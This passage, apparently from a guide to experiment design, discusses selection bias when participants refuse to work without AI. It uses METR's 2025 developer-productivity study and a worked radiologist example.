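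Meeting all four requirements doesn't guarantee that participants understood the task. A short quiz on the scoring rule before the first decision would at least identify those who didn't.

### People who refuse to work without AI

Some people will not join an experiment if they might have to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described how this undermined one of its own experiments. The experiment measured how quickly software developers finished their work, not whether they followed advice, but any study with a no-AI condition could have the same problem.

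In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a new experiment that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. Developers described each task they planned to do and were then randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for it. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

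METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. AI would have saved the most time on these tasks.

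METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which partly explains the problem. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI. The data come from the tools of late 2025, and METR predicted that the problem would grow as AI improved.

Refusing to join and holding back tasks both happen before the random assignment. The comparison is still fair for the people and tasks that remain, but those are no longer typical. Dropping out after the assignment is worse because it makes the two conditions differ in more than the use of AI. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they have no AI, the unaided tasks that remain will be easier, and the AI will seem less helpful than it is.

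The same kind of selection could hide influence in a study of advice. Suppose 60 of a hospital's 100 radiologists switch to the AI's answer in 10% of disagreements, and the other 40, who rely on it heavily, switch in 50%. If they all disagree with the AI equally often, the average switch rate is 26%. If half of the heavy users don't take part because they refuse to read without AI, the average among the remaining 80 is (60 × 10% + 20 × 50%) / 80 = 20%. The study would then miss half of the radiologists whose reliance on the AI the hospital most needs to know about. The peer review experiment at ICML could have a similar gap, because it included only reviewers who were willing to work with or without a language model.

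METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks. It also considered having each developer work either always with AI or always without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. Whatever the design, researchers should record how many people decline, why they decline, and how much they already use AI. If the people who decline are mostly heavy users, the published estimate probably understates the AI's influence on the whole workforce.
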